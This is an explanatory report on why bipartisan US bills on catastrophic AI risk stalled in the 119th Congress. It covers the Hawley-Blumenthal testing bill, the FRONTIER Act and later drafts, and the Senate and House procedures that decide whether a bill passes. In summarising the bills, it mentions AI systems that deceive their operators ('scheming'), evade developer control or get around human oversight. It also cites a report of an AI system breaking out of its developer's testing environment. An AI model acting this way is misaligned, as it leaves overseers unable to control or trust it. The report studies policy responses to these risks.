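# Why bipartisan bills on catastrophic AI risk stalled in the 119th US Congress

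## What is a catastrophic-risk bill, and what must happen for it to become law?

The 119th United States Congress opened on January 3, 2025 and ends on January 3, 2027. In it, Republicans and Democrats jointly introduced several bills to prevent catastrophes caused by the most advanced artificial intelligence systems. As of December 6, 2026, none had become law. Observers have blamed the committees that control such bills, a dispute over state AI laws, White House opposition, industry lobbying, competition with China, and a preference for bills on child safety. Judging between these explanations requires knowing which bills count as catastrophic-risk bills and where in the legislative process a bill can fail.

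### Which bills count

A precise definition of catastrophic risk appears in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Under it, a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also take one of these forms:

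- The model gives help that is not publicly available in developing or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon.
- The model, with no meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations, counting later fine-tuning. The definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that anyone could find elsewhere in much the same form, as well as falls in share prices of any size. It also requires the harm to come from a single incident, which excludes gradual job losses and probably two thousand separate frauds of a million dollars each.

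The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), by Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, has the same computing threshold but doesn't define catastrophic risk. It would set up a federal testing program for "adverse AI incidents", which include loss of control, weaponization by foreign adversaries or terrorists, threats to critical infrastructure, and "scheming", in which an AI system deceives its operators. They also include serious erosion of civil liberties, competition and healthy labor markets. The bill sets no minimum number of casualties, and its loose wording on loss of control could cover any system that behaves contrary to its instructions. Read literally, that includes many ordinary malfunctions.

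This report therefore classifies bills by their main provisions rather than the terms they use. A catastrophic-risk bill mainly requires AI developers or a federal agency to assess, prevent or respond to mass casualties or very large damage from advanced AI, whether through weapons, cyberattacks or loss of human control. It is bipartisan if it has sponsors from both parties. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill counts as a catastrophic-risk bill despite its clause on labor markets, because its main provision is mandatory testing of the most powerful systems.

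Plenty of AI bills do not qualify. The American Action Forum's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy Tracker*, kept by a Washington think tank, sorts federal AI bills into five categories, and the one called "Mitigating Harms" holds bills on children's chatbots, copyright and layoffs. Anyone who counted the bills under that heading as evidence of concern about catastrophe would get far too high a number. These are typical of the neighboring subjects:

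| Subject | Example and lead sponsor | Main provision | Committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children | CHATBOT Act (Ted Cruz) | Parental controls and consent for minors' chatbot accounts | Senate Commerce |
| Copyright | CLEAR Act (Adam Schiff) | Developers must disclose copyrighted works used in training | Senate Judiciary |
| Jobs | AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act (Josh Hawley) | Employers must report layoffs and hiring linked to AI | Senate Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions |
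| Deepfakes | American Leadership in AI Act (Ted Lieu), in part | Victims may sue for up to $250,000 in statutory damages | Seven House committees |

Lieu's bill is hard to classify. It would also have a federal center define technical measures of AI safety, but much of the rest covers research funding, workforce training and rules for government purchasing, so it belongs with the related bills rather than the catastrophic-risk bills. Bills on energy prices are easier to exclude because they concern data centers' effect on household electricity costs, not what AI models can do.

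Some members of Congress make the same distinction. In a statement titled *AI Research and Threat Assessment Act*, Rep. Sherman's office complains that the industry's limited safety research deals with "relatively moderate harms such as risks to privacy" and almost never with "truly catastrophic risks".

### Introduction, referral and markup

No one can stop a senator from introducing a bill. The Senate then assigns the bill to a committee, a step called referral. *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025), by the Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research staff, explains that the Senate almost always chooses the one committee whose subject predominates in the bill. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, even though the Department of Energy would run its testing program.

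In the House, the Speaker refers a bill, on the parliamentarian's advice, to every committee with authority over some part of it. The FRONTIER Act therefore went to the Committee on Energy and Commerce and the Committee on Science, Space, and Technology (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026).

The committee's chair then decides which bills the committee considers. Chairs come from the majority party, and Republicans have held both chambers throughout this Congress. Ted Cruz of Texas chairs Senate Commerce, and Maria Cantwell of Washington is its senior Democrat, or ranking member. Brett Guthrie of Kentucky chairs House Energy and Commerce, and Brian Babin of Texas chairs House Science.

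A committee chair may hold hearings on a bill but doesn't have to. The bill ordinarily does need a markup, the meeting at which committee members vote on amendments and then on whether to send the bill to the full chamber. A majority of the committee can defeat the bill there, but this rarely happens because chairs seldom schedule a markup they expect to lose. Far more often, the chair never schedules one. Committees receive many more bills than they can handle, according to the Congressional Research Service. Most bills therefore never get a markup, and the lack of one is weak evidence that anyone opposed the bill.

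Cantwell cannot force or veto a markup. Her leverage comes later, on the Senate floor, where a bill that split the committee along party lines will have trouble getting enough votes.

Under Rule XIV of the Senate's standing rules, a senator can bypass a committee by having a new bill placed directly on the calendar of bills eligible for debate. A senator can do the same with a fresh copy of a bill that a committee has ignored. But the majority leader decides whether a bill on the calendar reaches the floor.

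### The Senate floor

John Thune of South Dakota holds that post. By custom, only the majority leader proposes which bills the Senate takes up. The Congressional Research Service's *The Legislative Process on the Senate Floor* (2026) describes the two ways the leader can do so.

The quick way is unanimous consent. The leaders' offices first send a notice, known as the hotline, asking whether any senator objects to passing the bill. If none does, the Senate can pass it in minutes without a vote. The Senate can also use unanimous consent to take a bill away from a committee that has not acted on it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *How Measures Are Brought to the Senate Floor*. But a single senator can block this route by telling the leadership of an objection, which is called a hold.

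The slow way starts with a motion to proceed to the bill. Senate rules set no time limit on debating that motion, so opponents can filibuster, or prolong debate to prevent a vote. Ending a filibuster requires a vote for cloture, which normally takes 60 senators. After the leader files for cloture, the Senate waits two days of session, votes, and may then debate for up to 30 more hours. This only settles whether to take up the bill, and opponents can force the same procedure again on the bill itself, so one contested bill can tie up the floor for a week or more. Final passage needs only a simple majority.

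In August 2026 the Senate had 53 Republicans, 45 Democrats and 2 independents who sit with the Democrats, according to AAHKS's *119th Congress Leadership & Key Committee Reference* (2026), a directory from an association of surgeons. To reach 60 votes, a bill backed by every Republican would have needed seven votes from the other side, and one backed by every Democrat and independent would have needed thirteen Republicans. Bipartisan sponsorship is therefore close to a requirement in the Senate, but a bill with one sponsor from each party still needs 58 more votes.

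Like votes, Senate floor time is scarce, so a majority leader will naturally spend it on a bill that has 60 supporters rather than one that might not. Opponents therefore have influence well before debate begins, because the prospect of a filibuster makes a bill look like a poor use of a week.

### The House and the president

A bill that passes the Senate must also pass the House in identical wording. Speaker Mike Johnson of Louisiana and the rest of the Republican leadership decide whether it gets a House vote. Most bills that reach the House floor do so under "suspension of the rules", which allows 40 minutes of debate and no amendments but requires the support of two-thirds of those voting. The House Press Gallery's *Party Breakdown* listed 218 Republicans, 214 Democrats, one independent and two vacancies in spring 2026. With all 433 members voting, two-thirds would be 289, far more than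 either party has.

The alternative is a special rule, a resolution that sets the terms of debate for one bill and lets a simple majority pass it. The Rules Committee, which has nine Republicans and four Democrats, writes these resolutions. It generally acts for the Speaker, so a bill the Speaker does not want cannot pass this way either. If the House changes the Senate's text, the two chambers trade amendments or appoint a joint committee to negotiate, and either chamber can let the bill die by declining to agree.

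The president then has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto the bill. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, or 67 senators if all 100 vote. Congress rarely succeeds in overriding a veto, and the Congressional Research Service concludes that it usually has to accommodate the president's position earlier in the process. President Trump's objections could therefore affect a bill's chances long before it reached the White House.

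The president can block a bill more easily at the end of a Congress. A bill that the president doesn't sign normally becomes law after the ten days, but not if Congress has adjourned for good in the meantime. If a bill reached Trump after about December 22, 2026, the ten days would not be over when the 119th Congress ended, and he could block the bill by not signing it.

### Must-pass bills and the lame-duck session

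A bill can fail at many stages on its own, so sponsors often try to attach it to one that Congress must pass, usually the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense policy bill. Senators may generally propose amendments on unrelated subjects until cloture, while House amendments must ordinarily be on the bill's subject. Attaching a proposal to the NDAA avoids the need for separate floor time, but majority leaders can block the amendment by filling the available slots. Even if it is added, negotiators from the two chambers can easily drop a controversial proposal when they settle the final text.

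The last chance to complete these steps is the lame-duck session, the weeks between the November election and the start of the new Congress. Members who have lost their seats still vote, and the old majority still controls both chambers. Democrats won both chambers in the election. In October, the law firm WilmerHale had predicted in *Lame Duck, High Stakes* (2026) that this result would give Republicans the strongest incentive to act before January 3 and Democrats more reason to put off broad bargains until they were in charge.

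By November 30 Congress had less than three weeks of work scheduled, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Congress Strains to Finish Lame-Duck Business* (2026). Members faced a December 11 deadline to avoid a government shutdown. Politico's examples of other business ranged from the defense and farm bills to college athletics and a ban on stock trading by members of Congress, but included no AI bill.

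Every bill still pending on January 3, 2027 expires. Sponsors can introduce the same text the next day, but it gets a new number and a new referral, and has to go through every stage again.

### Three tests for an explanation

A bill can fail in so many ways that almost any explanation of why these bills stalled will sound plausible. Three questions help separate the good explanations from the rest.

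An obstacle cannot explain a delay that came before it. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill dates from September 29, 2025, so Congress's heavy workload in December 2026 cannot account for the fourteen months before it. The FRONTIER Act dates only from July 23, 2026, and the House spent six weeks since then in recess, as Solender (2026) reported in the Axios article *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. Lack of time therefore explains the FRONTIER Act's delay much better than the Hawley-Blumenthal bill's.

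The 60-vote threshold applies to nearly all legislation, so it does not by itself explain why some bills failed while others passed or advanced. Solender recalls that the Congress of 2021–2022 passed a $1.2 trillion infrastructure law and the first major gun safety law in decades under the same threshold. The House was also willing to consider some legislation related to AI. On September 15, 2026, *AI regulation stalls in Congress as House votes on data center costs* (St. George, 2026) reported that the House was preparing to vote on a bill to shield residents from data center costs, while no vote on AI regulation was in sight.

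A permitting bill debated in the lame-duck session is an even closer comparison. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Chairman Guthrie Delivers Floor Remarks on Bipartisan Permitting Reform* (2026), dated December 1, gives Guthrie's remarks in the House debate on the bill, which had already cleared the Senate. His committee had held 18 hearings with 81 witnesses in preparation. It is therefore not enough to say that the AI bills stalled because Congress no longer passes bipartisan bills or because there was no time. Either explanation would also have to include a reason why permitting got the hearings and floor time.

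The hardest test is whether removing the obstacle would have been enough, because a bill must clear every stage in turn. In a made-up case where a bill has an even chance at each of five stages, it would become law about 3 percent of the time, and removing one stage entirely would raise that only to about 6 percent. A sympathetic committee chair, for example, might therefore have changed very little.

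Decisions at each stage depend on what people expect at later ones, though. A committee chair who expects the majority leader to refuse floor time has little reason to schedule a markup, and a majority leader who expects a veto has little reason to spend a week on cloture. A bill can therefore stall in committee because of opposition expected at a later stage, even if no one ever has to act on that opposition. Removing it could allow the bill to advance through several stages.

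## Which bills were introduced, and how far did each get?

The two main bipartisan bills on catastrophic risk, the Hawley-Blumenthal bill and the FRONTIER Act, were referred to committee, and the latest available records show no further action on either. A newer bipartisan proposal, the SAFE AI Act, was still a draft in early December. Their requirements differ widely, from government testing of models to private audits, which affects who had reason to object.

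### The Hawley-Blumenthal bill

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) centers on a testing program. The Secretary of Energy would have 90 days from enactment to set up an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program, which would measure how likely AI systems are to cause the "adverse AI incidents" listed in the bill. Some of the testing would be classified. Testers would have to attack a model's safeguards at least as hard as they expect real attackers to, using teams with the skills of a sophisticated adversary. Each developer would then get a formal report on the risks.

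The bill covers anyone who designs, owns or substantially modifies a system above its threshold of 10^26 computing operations for use in commerce. It has no revenue floor, so a startup that substantially modified a freely downloadable model of that size would have the same duties as the company that built it. The Energy Secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress enacted a joint resolution approving it. That would make the threshold hard to adjust if developers learned to build equally dangerous systems with less computing power.

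A covered developer would have to take part in the program and hand over whatever the Secretary asks for, which could include the model's code, training data and weights (the numerical values learned in training). This is a lot to ask, because a company that loses control of its weights has in effect lost the model. Nobody could deploy a covered system without meeting both duties.

The bar on deployment applies only to developers that don't take part in the tests, so a company that cooperated fully could release a model that did badly on every one. The bar also covers only releases outside the company, including open-source releases. A developer that refused to cooperate could therefore keep using its model internally, although it would owe the fine.

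That fine is at least $1 million a day, with no stated maximum. A markup might have fixed at least one gap in the drafting. The duty to take part has no start date, so it would apply from enactment, up to 90 days before the program had to exist.

Much of the bill is meant to give Congress evidence for later laws. Within 360 days of enactment, the Secretary would have to send Congress a detailed plan for permanent federal oversight and update it at least once a year. The plan would recommend standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements, and outline ways to monitor AI hardware and cloud computing automatically.

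The program would also assess whether the tested systems could approach "artificial superintelligence". The bill defines this as AI that can work autonomously for long periods, match or exceed people at most tasks, and potentially modify itself in ways that get around human control. If such AI seemed likely to arise, the program would have to develop options for preventing or managing it, including "potential nationalization". The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

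S. 2938 would not set a safety standard that models must meet, so Congress would have to pass another law to set one. The bill also has no clause on state laws, so it was of little use to anyone who wanted a single national rule.

Hawley introduced the bill with Blumenthal as his only cosponsor, according to the U.S. Senate record. In June 2026, the bill tracker LegisLetter still listed the referral to Senate Commerce as the latest action (*S. 2938*, 2025). That September, almost a year after introducing the bill, the two senators were pressing congressional leaders for a vote, Solender reported.

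### The Great American AI Act draft

In June 2026, House members Obernolte and Trahan published the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft, meaning bill text released for comment before formal introduction. The draft is 269 pages long, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

Much of that length came from other bills. The law firm DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) found provisions from several bipartisan bills on cybersecurity, AI education, fraud, whistleblower protection and the energy efficiency of data centers. One of these bills, the Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act, would write into law the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests advanced AI models. The Commerce Secretary would appoint CAISI's director, who would oversee evaluations of American and foreign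 AI systems.

According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft would also have overridden state laws for three years and required developers with more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year to publish frameworks for managing their models' risks.

Supporters of AI regulation were torn about the draft. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called it the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it overrode so many state laws. Brendan Steinhauser, head of the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, praised the draft's focus on catastrophic risk and loss of control but opposed it for the same reason.

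Seven weeks later, on July 23, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the draft's frontier AI provisions as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. They had narrowed its preemption of state laws after hearing from interested groups, according to Capitol Releases, which republishes statements from members of Congress.

The July bill also changed the definitions. The June draft counted a developer as a frontier developer only if its gross revenue exceeded $50 million, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains. The July bill dropped that test for the basic category and added models deceiving their developers to the list of critical safety incidents, and both changes widened the bill's reach. But it also narrowed its reach by requiring the deaths or damage in a catastrophe to come from a single incident, which the draft had not done.

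### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, numbered H.R. 9925, sorts developers into three tiers by their revenue and their spending on AI development over the previous 36 months. Each tier has its own duties as well as those of the tiers below. The main ones in the U.S. House of Representatives text are these:

| Tier | Revenue and AI spending over 36 months | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | Publish a report with each new or substantially modified model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
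| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending | Publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk; hire an outside auditor every year; report regularly on risks from internal use; register with the Commerce Department |
| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending | Hire a licensed organization to judge whether its risk management is adequate |

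A company would have to exceed both thresholds to move up a tier. A laboratory that had spent $3 billion on AI but earned $20 million would remain in the lowest tier and would not have to publish a safety framework, however capable its models were. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, could raise the thresholds but not lower them.

Developers must report incidents such as theft of a model's weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, and loss of control of a model. They must also report a model's use of deception to get around their controls if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behavior and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must also tell law enforcement within 24 hours.

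The auditor hired by a large developer checks only whether the company kept to its own framework, so a company with a lax framework could get a clean audit. The licensed organizations, which the bill calls independent verification organizations, have the harder task of judging whether the framework and the company's practices are good enough.

The bill requires a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account how likely and how large each is. It sets no upper limit on the risk, so a verifier that expected a model to cure several major diseases could approve it despite a considerable chance of mass casualties. Two verifiers could also easily disagree about the same model.

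Verifiers would report to the company and the Under Secretary at least every six months. The company would have 14 days to describe what it had done or planned to do about any recommended corrections, and the verifier would then have seven days to give an opinion on whether that was adequate. The bill does not directly order a company to make the corrections, but it allows for regulations that would.

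Each company would hire its own licensed verifier, which creates a temptation to choose a lenient one. The bill tries to counter this by requiring verifiers to be independent of the industry. It also requires the Under Secretary to revoke a verifier's license if the models it approved turn out not to meet the standard, unless the verifier had warned of the problem and the company had ignored it. But nobody could sue a licensed verifier over a catastrophe except for willful misconduct that caused death or serious injury.

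Violating the reporting, audit or verification duties would cost a company up to $1 million a day, a figure that Hawley and Blumenthal's bill set as the minimum. State attorneys general could choose to receive the companies' reports and could bring their own cases, notifying the federal government first where possible.

The bill's strongest power is in section 8. The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The process has several steps:

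1. The Secretary issues a provisional order on a preliminary determination of imminent risk. The company normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip this if the danger is too close.
2. The company has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days from the request to hold it and decide. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at the latest.
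3. The Secretary may then issue a final order, backed by written findings. It lasts 90 days, and each renewal requires a new finding.
4. The company can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, which can set it aside if it is arbitrary or unlawful. The order stays in force during the case unless the court suspends it.

Disobeying an order could bring penalties of up to $10 million a day and, if the violation was willful, up to 10 years in prison. Unlike the bar on deployment in S. 2938, an order could also stop a company from using a model internally. But the government would first have to find a present or impending danger, so a model that would become dangerous only after another year of development would not qualify.

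Section 8 would also be the only way any federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would therefore give the executive branch a new power but bar it from using others it might claim under existing law for this purpose.

The rest of the system would take much longer to start. Large developers would have a year from enactment to publish their frameworks. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the rules for licensing verifiers, and the largest developers would then have up to a year after the first suitable license was issued to hire a verifier, so verification might not begin until 18 months or more after the bill became law.

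The bill would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers concerning third-party audits, incident reports or the disclosure of catastrophic risks. This ban has no expiry date, unlike the preemption in the June draft. States could still regulate the companies and people who use AI, protect minors, set rules for their own purchases, and enforce general laws that do not single out AI developers.

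Three Republicans (Obernolte, Erin Houchin of Indiana and Scott Franklin of Florida) and three Democrats (Trahan, Scott Peters of California and Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia) sponsored the bill from the start. They gave different reasons for supporting it in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). Franklin stressed that the bill spared startups. Houchin pointed to an AI system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week. Subramanyam called the situation a "four-alarm fire" and said the bill was imperfect, but he wanted something that could pass in this Congress.

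LegiScan recorded nothing after the referral of July 23 as of September 9.

### The November and December proposals

Trahan then changed course, releasing a section-by-section summary of an updated FRONTIER Act on November 19, with the full text to follow, according to the Targeted News Service. Obernolte was not on the new version. Trahan said she was still in talks with him, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), published on December 4 in the AI policy newsletter Transformer.

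The revised bill kept the independent verifiers and the government's power to block dangerous models. It would not set binding federal safety standards. The largest reported change was that it would no longer override stronger state laws. The earlier version, which would have overridden them, had sponsors from both parties, but its leading Republican had not yet signed on to the revision.

Also on November 19, Democrats Sara Jacobs of California and Don Beyer of Virginia and Republican Celeste Maloy of Utah released an outline of their own bill (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). By early December the outline had become a discussion draft, the SAFE AI Act.

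Hashim and his coauthors considered it the strongest of the new proposals. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before they are used internally or released. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

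The draft also covers AI systems that help build their successors. CAISI could limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities, or the resources used to develop them, and could require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues concluded that this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. No other proposal discussed here would give the government that as a routine power, although an emergency order under the FRONTIER Act could halt development of a particular model.

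Hashim and his coauthors thought that the biggest weakness of the draft SAFE AI Act was its timetable. The power to issue emergency orders would begin almost at once, but most of the other measures would take 18 months. The July FRONTIER Act has a similar delay. An agency needs more than a few weeks to hire evaluators and write technical standards, but models may change a great deal in the meantime.

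Of the three newest proposals, only the SAFE AI Act had a Republican sponsor. The third was the MONITOR Act, a Senate bill by Adam Schiff, a California Democrat. It would set up a licensing system requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, whereas the FRONTIER Act would let them release a model unless the government finds an imminent danger. The MONITOR Act would rely on independent verifiers, while the SAFE AI Act would have the government do the testing.

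Like Schiff's bill, the AI bills from John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, and Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, had no support from the other party. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described an unpublished draft that Senate negotiators were working on, which included a duty of care for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models.

### Narrower bills

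Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, have introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, the third bipartisan catastrophic-risk bill to get beyond the drafting stage. It would require the largest AI developers to be able to shut down a system that malfunctions, causes serious harm or slips out of human control. These developers would also have to report incidents and keep forensic records of them, according to Lieu's office. The act counts as a catastrophic-risk bill because its main subject is loss of control.

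Two other bills come close to the definition. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would direct CAISI to track how well AI systems can research and develop later models by themselves. The office of Rep. George Whitesides, a California Democrat who co-leads the bill, presents it as a response to a July statement signed by more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace automated AI development. The bill would give the government information about a possible route to loss of control, but monitoring alone would not stop a dangerous system.

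The second is the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, which Schiff and Whitesides introduced in July 2026 with two Republicans, Senator Jim Banks of Indiana and Representative Bob Latta of Ohio. It would let AI developers share information about security threats and coordinate their responses, according to the Office of Sen. Adam Schiff (2026). One such threat is distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the outputs of someone else's. The bill falls outside the definition used here because it mainly permits companies to cooperate and does not require them to prevent a catastrophe.

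This list also excludes separate whistleblower bills. Protecting employees who report dangers could help prevent a catastrophe, but the government receiving their reports would still have no rules on catastrophic risk to enforce.

### How far the main proposals got

The table compares the main proposals, with the one-party MONITOR Act for contrast.

| Proposal and date | Sponsors | Main duty | Federal body in charge | Effect on state laws | Furthest known step |
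|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S. 2938, September 29, 2025 | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | Take part in government testing before release | Energy Department | No clause | Referred to Senate Commerce; no later action as of June 2026 |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) | Large developers publish risk frameworks | CAISI, for evaluations | Overrides state laws for three years | Discussion draft; partly replaced by the FRONTIER Act |
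| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, July 23, 2026 | Obernolte, Houchin, Franklin (R); Trahan, Peters, Subramanyam (D) | Risk frameworks, audits, incident reports and, for the largest, licensed verification | Commerce Department | Bars new state obligations on developers in three areas | Referred to House Energy and Commerce and House Science; no later action as of September 9, 2026 |
| Revised FRONTIER Act, November 19, 2026 | Trahan (D) | Independent verification, without binding federal standards | Commerce Department | Leaves stronger state laws in place | Published without Obernolte; not law as of December 6, 2026 |
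| SAFE AI Act, November 19, 2026 | Maloy (R); Beyer, Jacobs (D) | Government testing and safety standards | Commerce Department | Leaves stronger state laws in place | Discussion draft as of December 4, 2026 |
| MONITOR Act, by December 4, 2026 | Schiff (D) | Approval before release | Commerce Department | Leaves stronger state laws in place | Introduced |

### How unusual is the stall?

Most bills in Congress fail. Members introduced roughly 16,000 bills in the 118th Congress (2023–2024), and 274 of them, less than 2%, became law. The share in the previous Congress was slightly above 2%. These figures understate what sponsors achieve, because Congress often passes the text of one bill as part of another.

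If each of the three bipartisan catastrophic-risk bills that members formally introduced had the average 2 percent chance of becoming law, and their chances were independent, there was about a 6 percent chance that at least one would become law. Bills with sponsors from both parties may do better than average, but even at 10 percent each, that chance would be only about 27 percent. The failure of all three to become law by December 2026 therefore needs no special explanation.

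*From Proposals to Enactment*, a paper Khan, Rushdi and Akengin presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025, classifies 150 federal AI bills by subject and status. The bills came from Congress.gov and date from 2017 to August 2025. Three had passed, none of them on AI safety. Another 89, or 59.3 percent, had stalled in committee. Most of the rest had seen no action after introduction, were waiting on a chamber's calendar or had expired.

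The researchers argue that Congress is especially slow to act on AI. As evidence, they report that 4.23 percent of AI bills either passed or were voted down, compared with 6.25 percent of all bills. But by their own counts, three of the 150 AI bills passed and one failed, which is 2.7 percent. The categories in their chart also add up to 146 bills rather than 150.

The measure is strange in any case, because it counts a defeat as progress. It is simpler to compare the shares that became law. Three of the 150 AI bills did, or 2 percent, which is about the same share as for bills in general.

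Khan and colleagues also used logistic regression to estimate how a bill's features relate to its odds of stalling. They found no clear effect from having sponsors from both parties. The only significant predictor was the number of sponsors, and bills with more sponsors were more likely to stall (p = 0.027). They suggest that a broader coalition may slow a bill down by creating more debate.

That result is too weak to explain why the FRONTIER Act, with its six sponsors, stalled. The model has 12 predictors, and testing that many creates a good chance that at least one will look significant by luck. The usual correction would require a p-value below about 0.004. The researchers say they applied such a correction, but the p-values they report for the other features look uncorrected. Because so few bills reached a vote, the model also had few successes to learn from.

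The data also ends too early to include the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, introduced a month later, or the FRONTIER Act, introduced almost a year later. It does include bills from the first eight months of the current Congress, but calling them stalled was premature because they still had about 16 months to advance when the data ended.

AI bills from the same Congress make a better comparison. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on September 17 that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. It also describes a measure requiring transparency, incident reports and outside audits. These are the main subjects of the FRONTIER Act, but the LegiScan record from September 9 shows no committee vote on that bill.

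Committees were clearly willing to work on AI in the summer of 2026, and the House floor held up AI bills of many kinds.

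## Did committee jurisdiction and congressional leaders stop the bills?

Four Republicans largely controlled whether a catastrophic-risk bill got a vote. Ted Cruz set the Senate Commerce Committee's agenda, John Thune set the Senate floor's, and Brett Guthrie and Mike Johnson had similar powers in the House. By the end of September 2026, none of them had brought either of the two main bipartisan bills to a vote. Their control of the agenda may not fully explain why the bills stalled, because Cruz and Thune were working on a bill of their own at the time, and even among members without that control, few supported the existing bills.

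### One supporter on the committee

Neither Josh Hawley nor Richard Blumenthal sits on Senate Commerce, the committee that received Hawley's bill. Hawley's committees are Judiciary, Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, and Small Business. A committee member can press the chair privately, question witnesses about a bill, or offer its text as an amendment when the committee marks up something else. Neither senator could do any of this on Commerce.

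By June 2026 the bill had gained one more cosponsor, Tennessee Republican Marsha Blackburn, but had no hearing or markup listed on LegisLetter's page for the U.S. Senate bill. Blackburn was the only one of the committee's 28 members to sign on. In August, Boudreaux reported in *Congress sluggish on federal AI framework* that no federal AI framework had come out of committee in either chamber. Late in September, Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat on the committee, ruled out any committee action on AI safety before the election, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill therefore went at least 13 months without a committee vote.

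Cruz's control of the agenda explains the lack of a markup, but not why none of the committee's 13 Democrats had cosponsored the bill by June. Maria Cantwell, the committee's top Democrat, favored something close to the bill's main idea. At a July 30 hearing on AI and telecommunications networks, she called for the federal government, including the National Laboratories, to lead the testing of frontier models, according to Senate Commerce Committee Democrats (2026). The Energy Department, which would run the bill's testing program, oversees most of those laboratories.

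If all 13 Democrats on the committee and Blackburn had voted for the bill, it would have had 14 of 28 votes, and a tied vote fails. Hawley needed the vote of one more Republican on the committee and a chair willing to bring the bill up.

The referral resulted partly from how Hawley and Blumenthal wrote the bill. Sponsors can often draft a bill so that it goes to a friendlier committee. Hawley said in September 2026 that he would introduce a bill on AI companies' liability, a subject that usually goes to the Judiciary Committee, where he and Blumenthal both sit.

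### Cruz's record before 2026

Before he became chairman, Cruz helped stop a much milder AI bill. The Future of AI Innovation Act of 2024, by Cantwell and Indiana Republican Todd Young, would have permanently established the U.S. AI Safety Institute (CAISI's predecessor) in law. According to the Senate Commerce Committee, more than 45 technology organizations called for a permanent institute, and the bill's cosponsors included Republicans Blackburn and Roger Wicker.

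During the markup, Cruz proposed replacing the whole bill with a ten-year moratorium on President Biden's executive order on AI, Biden's "AI Bill of Rights" and anything similar. Axios reported at the end of that Congress that no other senator supported the amendment. Supporters then hoped to attach the bill and several others to must-pass legislation, but a few Republican holdouts, including Cruz, blocked this. Cruz regarded the bills as an extension of the Biden administration's regulatory approach. Young complained that nobody had raised a substantive objection to the proposal.

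Cruz was then in the minority, and Cantwell chaired the committee. Cruz lost in committee but still prevailed, because leaders assembling a must-pass bill in the last weeks of a Congress tend to leave out whatever a few determined senators oppose. Giving someone else the chairmanship would not have taken away his power to block bills this way.

The 2024 election may also have helped him. Republicans had just won both chambers and the White House, so those with doubts about the bills could wait. Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, said he and Johnson had agreed to finish AI legislation that year, and blamed Senate Republicans for walking away after the election.

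As chairman, Cruz began with deregulation. In September 2025, the same month that Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their bill, he introduced the SANDBOX Act, which would let AI companies apply for temporary waivers from federal regulations that hold back their products. Applicants would have to describe the risks and how they would manage them. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, by contrast, would add a new condition for releasing a model.

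By the fall of 2026 Cruz's position had changed. He was negotiating a bill on catastrophic AI risk with Thune and Klobuchar, and said he shared the concerns behind recent warnings about AI safety.

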